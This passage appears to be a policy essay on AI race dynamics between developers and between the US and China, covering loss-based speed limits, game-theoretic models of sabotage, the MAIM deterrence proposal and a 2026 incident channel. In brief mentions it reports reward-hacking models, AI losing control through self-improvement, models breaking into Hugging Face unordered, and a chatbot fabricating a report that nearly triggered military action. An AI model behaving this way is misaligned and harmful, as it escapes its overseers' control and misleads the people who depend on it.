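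|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without breaking the agreement. This could even increase the danger, because a model that learns from rewards may earn them in ways its developers never intended.

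A developer under a limit would also have an incentive to game the measurement by making its model look worse than it is. It could, for example, measure the loss shortly before training finished. A rival couldn't detect this from the published number alone, though an inspector with access to the training run could.

Kaplan's objections are stronger against using loss as the only limit than against using it at all. OpenAI had suggested combining loss with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to work on shared measures. A limit on both loss and a score for the finished model would be harder to get around. Even so, developers could improve their methods while the limit was in place and then advance quickly once it loosened.

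The promise that sustains cooperation in the repeated game is to hold back as long as the rival does and to race again if an inspector finds that the rival has cheated. None of the four promises takes this form. Antitrust law may be part of the reason. If OpenAI made Anthropic that offer and Anthropic accepted, a court might treat their agreement as a restriction of output.

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to give the government power to block dangerous models and impose the waiting period. Every American developer would then face the same rules, so a company that slowed down would have less reason to fear that a domestic competitor was racing ahead.

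An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. He opposes stopping development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Under such a deal, each government would have to rely on detecting cheating while it could still respond.

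## Why rivals might attack each other's AI projects, and what would remove the incentive

A government that catches its rival racing ahead in AI could attack the rival's project. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Israel made a preventive attack in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was still years away from producing a weapon. Its attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in the Sinai, is the usual example of pre-emption, although historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked.

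These two kinds of attack need different remedies. A government that could prove it wasn't about to strike would remove its rival's reason for pre-emption. But that proof wouldn't reassure a rival that worries about how strong the government will be in five years, because of the commitment problem.

Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have made them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union also raised the idea in 1969. Neither superpower attacked. This gives some reason to expect restraint over AI, but both superpowers could rely on their own nuclear weapons to deter a Chinese nuclear attack.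 They might have been more willing to strike if China had been developing a technology that could make those weapons useless.

### What companies can and can't do

A frontier developer that broke into a competitor's computers to ruin its work would be committing a crime. Developers therefore fight in other ways, such as suing each other, hiring away researchers, copying models and lobbying for rules that hurt a competitor. Musk's lawsuits could have cost OpenAI a great deal, but they didn't stop it from training models. Police and courts also protect companies, so they have little reason to strike first out of fear.

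Sabotage is mainly a danger between governments, whose intelligence agencies break into foreign computers as part of their job. Companies would still be the victims, because they own most of the data centers. Companies also influence how frightened foreign governments are. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which an analyst in Beijing could reasonably find alarming.

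Disputes between companies can also turn into disputes between governments. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, writes that on September 8, 2026, three American agencies took up the developers' complaint and accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. China still took part in AI talks with the United States later that month.

### Schelling's fear of surprise attack

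Two governments may attack each other even if both would prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he thinks the other is afraid of him.

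The same problem can arise between two governments with these illustrative values:

| What happens | Value to a government |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 |
| It strikes while the rival waits | 6 |
| Both strike | 3 |
| It waits while the rival strikes | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will strike with probability p. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) + 3p. Striking is better if

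6(1 − p) + 3p > 10(1 − p), or p > 4/7,

which is about 57 percent.

A government can become that suspicious because fear can feed on itself. Suppose neither government knows which of four types the other is. Each has a 30 percent chance of being a type that would strike whatever it expected the other to do. Each has a 15 percent chance of valuing a first strike at 9 instead of 6, which lowers its threshold to 25 percent, and another 15 percent chance of valuing it at 8, which gives a threshold of 40 percent. In the remaining 40 percent of cases, it has the values in the table.

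The 30 percent chance of facing a rival that is certain to attack is enough to make the most nervous type strike, which raises the chance of an attack to 45 percent. The next type then strikes too, which raises it to 60 percent. Even the calmest type strikes when the chance is above 57 percent, so it strikes as well. If the chance of facing a rival that is certain to attack were 20 percent, no other type would strike.

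Being able to recover from an attack can stop this chain. If a government could rebuild quickly enough that being struck while waiting was worth 2.5 instead of 0, its threshold would be 4/4.5, or 89 percent. The thresholds of the two nervous types would rise to 67 and 80 percent, so a 30 percent chance of facing a rival certain to attack would no longer make them strike.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a similar spiral between two states that suspect each other of being close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Each expects to be attacked if it looks close, so each wants to attack first.

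The spiral is probably weaker for AI projects than for nuclear missiles. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker, but wrecking a data center leaves the rival's hackers and air force intact. A government that waited and was struck could therefore still set back the attacker's project, so being struck first might be only slightly worse than both sides striking at once. That would change if governments came to depend on the AI systems themselves for attack and defense.

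A preventive attack can make sense even if the rival has no plans to strike. Suppose the future is worth 10 to a government if its rival never gains a decisive lead in AI, 0 if the rival does, and 6 if the government sabotages the rival's project. If r is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, waiting is worth 10(1 − r) on average, so sabotage is the better choice when r is above 40 percent.

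### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to use this motive to keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state understands this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in roughly this position and need to keep it stable.

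The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Under the usual definitions, such an attack is preventive, because it responds to what the rival may later be able to do.

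MAIM can work only if a lead in AI could be decisive, rivals could see it coming, sabotage would work, and the conflict would stay limited. Critics have challenged all four premises.

### Could a lead be decisive?

The main worry is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and his co-authors' term for AI recursively improving itself without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leading state might then find ways to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines or stop their missiles. Its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI, so they would have a reason to stop the project whether or not it kept control.

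In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubt that one state would get so far ahead. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. They also say that nuclear states could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate.

A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that a short lead could become a large gap in capability if progress accelerated. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the usual speed. This is a good reply, but it makes the premise depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

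Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can't stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. In the example above, a government only has to believe that a decisive lead is 40 percent likely for sabotage to make sense. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would need to be much more certain before it risked a war. In effect, they value sabotage at much less than 6, because it could lead to something worse than losing the race.

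### Could a rival see it coming?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to watch each other's projects through spying and, eventually, inspections. Large data centers are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI companies is lax.

Arnold argues that data centers and chips are an unreliable guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, although the United States had monitored Chinese AI for years. Intelligence agencies would have to follow a dozen or more developers in the United States alone, and a breakthrough might come before they understood the signs. Governments could also spread false information about their own progress. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because a state that learns how far its rival has come may also learn how to catch up.

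Poor information can lead a government to miss a real threat or to attack when there is none. Suppose a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in 10 years out of 100, and intelligence agencies detect this in nine of those years but also raise a false alarm in nine of the other 90. Half of the alarms are then correct, which is above the 40 percent that makes sabotage worthwhile. If the government treated each year separately, it would attack 18 times, nine of them by mistake.

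In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis finds the proposal circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. He also thinks fully automated AI research comes too late to be the red line, since a decisive advantage could follow soon afterward. A state could also approach that line so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

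Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, superintelligence would arrive months or years after AI research is automated. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI research is automated gradually and mostly out of sight.

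They also argue, correctly, that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But MAIM would improve on an ordinary race only if it helped states see more of each other's projects, and Abecassis objects that the threat would work only if states could already see a great deal.

### Would sabotage work?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could not protect a large AI project from a determined rival. Building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The rival could also interfere during construction.

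Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects rather than end them, partly because developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to damage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress. Such exercises are weak evidence because their results depend on the assumptions of the people who design and play them. Iraq is a stronger example, because it put much more effort into a secret nuclear weapons program after Israel bombed its reactor.

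In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, argue that a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. Even if sabotage always succeeded, the threat of it would therefore give a state little reason to halt.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that continuing its project costs 5, and that a rival has a 90 percent chance of destroying the project. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 and halting is worth 0, so the state continues. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten additional harm greater than 5/0.9, or about 5.6, by attacking something other than the AI project. Abecassis notes that strategists generally consider this kind of punishment more likely to escalate than a threat only to make the project fail.

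Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and refusing all negotiation would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but a much weaker one for deterrence, because the state is racing anyway.

### Would the conflict stay limited?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying to covert sabotage to open attack, so that neither side mistakes a small step for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities.

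Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be credible, because the victim could retaliate. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than retaliation. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data center as outrageous.

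Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe an attempt at total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop such an attempt is defending itself. Each government would probably defend its own threats this way but might not accept the same argument from its rival.

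The proposal also needs sabotage to deter without revealing the attacker and to serve as a warning, and it's hard for one attack to do both. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, and that, if other communication fails, a government can use an early attack to signal to its rival that it has crossed a line. That signal is lost if the victim takes the attack for an equipment failure. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous, because a government that expects sabotage could take an ordinary equipment failure for an attack.

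Most of these critics accept that governments might have a motive to sabotage each other's projects. They dispute that this motive would produce a stable standoff, and the replies have not answered their objections about visibility and escalation.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is not in a powerful country's own interest. A race would make catastrophes more likely, including nuclear conflict, and leave less time for safety research to succeed. Winning might not give a country complete control over the losers. International cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would provide most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

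If they are right, relations between the United States and China are more like Schelling's example, in which both sides do best when both hold back, than like a race in which each would rather cheat. The two governments would mainly need reassurance that the other will hold back. If each would do better by racing while the other holds back, they also need fast inspections and a penalty for cheating, as competing developers would.

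Their argument about domination helps because a country that can't dominate its rivals by winning has less to gain from racing and less to fear from losing. But this is the premise governments are least likely to take on trust. Even an American president who believed it couldn't be sure that China's leaders did.

### What would weaken the incentive

Several measures could make an attack less attractive, and each changes a different part of the two examples:

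| Measure | What it changes | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to recover | Being struck while waiting rises from 0 to 2.5 | It looks like preparation for a bid for dominance |
| Visibility | Estimates of p and r become more accurate | It confirms real threats and makes theft easier |
| Channel for explaining accidents | p rises less after an accident | A guilty government can use it to lie |
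| Slower progress | A rival's lead becomes worth 4 instead of 0 | One side slows down and the other doesn't |
| Shared benefits | A rival's lead becomes worth 6 or more | The leader stops sharing once it is ahead |

**Ability to recover.** A government could keep backups of important models and enough spare computing power to restart essential services after an attack. This raises the threshold for pre-emption from 57 to 89 percent. It can also weaken the case for a preventive attack, because sabotage achieves less against a project that recovers quickly. If sabotage were worth 4 instead of 6, r would have to exceed 60 percent instead of 40 for a preventive attack to be worthwhile.

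An AI project that can survive sabotage is dangerous because its owner could use it to gain dominance over rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, because a state with good enough defenses might think it could strike first and survive the response. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centers, and warn that even a rumor of fortification could cause alarm. A rival might attack during construction, because sabotage would be harder later.

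Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would fortify its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines. The strategy would probably reduce the danger of a surprise attack once the defenses were complete. Until then, it would give a rival a deadline for attacking and less information about the projects. Protecting the ability to recover while leaving the most advanced training open to inspection would avoid some of these problems.

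Better security against theft can have a similar side effect. As long as China can steal leading American models, it can't fall very far behind. If American companies made theft impossible, sabotage might become China's main way to close the gap. The companies have other good reasons to protect their models, including keeping them from criminals and terrorists, but they shouldn't expect better security to reassure Beijing.

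**Visibility.** Inspections would mainly help prevent mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, intelligence agencies raised nine false alarms in 100 years. If inspections reduced that to one, a government would attack by mistake once instead of nine times. But it would still attack in the nine years when the alarm was correct, and with more confidence. Inspections therefore need to come with some limit on what the projects do, so that inspectors have something reassuring to report.

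*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could inspect a facility on site and report only whether it was following the rules, which would reduce the risk of theft. It calls the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI. Abecassis prefers to monitor things that are easier to see, such as the production of advanced chips and their concentration in large data centers. Inspectors would have more time before a project became dangerous, but such early limits would also delay useful AI.

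**Slower progress** would make a lead of a few months less frightening, because less would change in that time. If being behind were worth 4 instead of 0, waiting would be worth 10(1 − r) + 4r, and sabotage would be the better choice only if r exceeded 67 percent. Slower progress would also give inspectors more time to detect cheating.

The obvious risk is that one side slows down alone, but a government can also slow its rival without slowing itself. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The restrictions may well protect that lead, but from Beijing's perspective they increase r, the chance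 that its rival gains a decisive advantage.

**Shared benefits.** A government has less reason to attack a rival's project if it would benefit from the project's success. If the rival's lead were worth 6 or more to that government, sabotage worth 6 would never be the better choice, however likely the lead was. Abecassis mentions offering shared benefits alongside threats but doesn't develop the idea.

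Sharing superintelligence is the hardest measure to carry out because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A promise to share it would have the same weakness. That promise would be easier to believe if the sharing started early and continued, for example through access to new medicines or to computing power that the other country physically controlled. Some of what the leading country shared could also help its rival build weapons, so it would have a reason to hold back the most valuable parts.

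### The US–China incident channel

The measure closest to existing is a channel for explaining accidents. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, warn that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, but if the models had entered a Chinese company's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

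In the spring of 2026, such an error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN report that Wang summarizes. An American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to examine the ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst realized that the report was baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

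On September 25, 2026, a week after CNN's story, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed it the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The announcement came with Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

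Wang thinks the ship incident led to the channel, because the talks that set up the channel took place two days after CNN's story. But neither government has connected the two, and public concern about AI was already growing quickly that month, so the timing is weak evidence.

The statements left most of the details open. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments also described the subject differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement says "AI".

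In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides still had to define a serious risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what would happen if one side failed to report. On November 10, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

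The speed of a report matters because a guilty government would also deny an attack. Suppose a data center fails and the government of its owners thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival caused it deliberately. If 95 percent of innocent rivals and 80 percent of guilty ones would call to deny it, a denial raises the chance of innocence to only 54 percent. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much stronger evidence of innocence. If 60 percent of innocent rivals and 10 percent of guilty ones would send one, it raises the chance to 86 percent.

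A rule that required each side to report its own runaway models within hours would therefore do more than a crisis hotline. It would also require companies to tell their governments quickly and admit failures that a foreign government could use against them.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had suspended several military talks the previous August to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. American politics can interrupt contact too. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China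 AI Safety Dialog*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement might prevent an AI system from starting an attack by itself, but in the cargo ship case, people made the decisions and believed what the AI had told them. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks doesn't mention the incident channel, and neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
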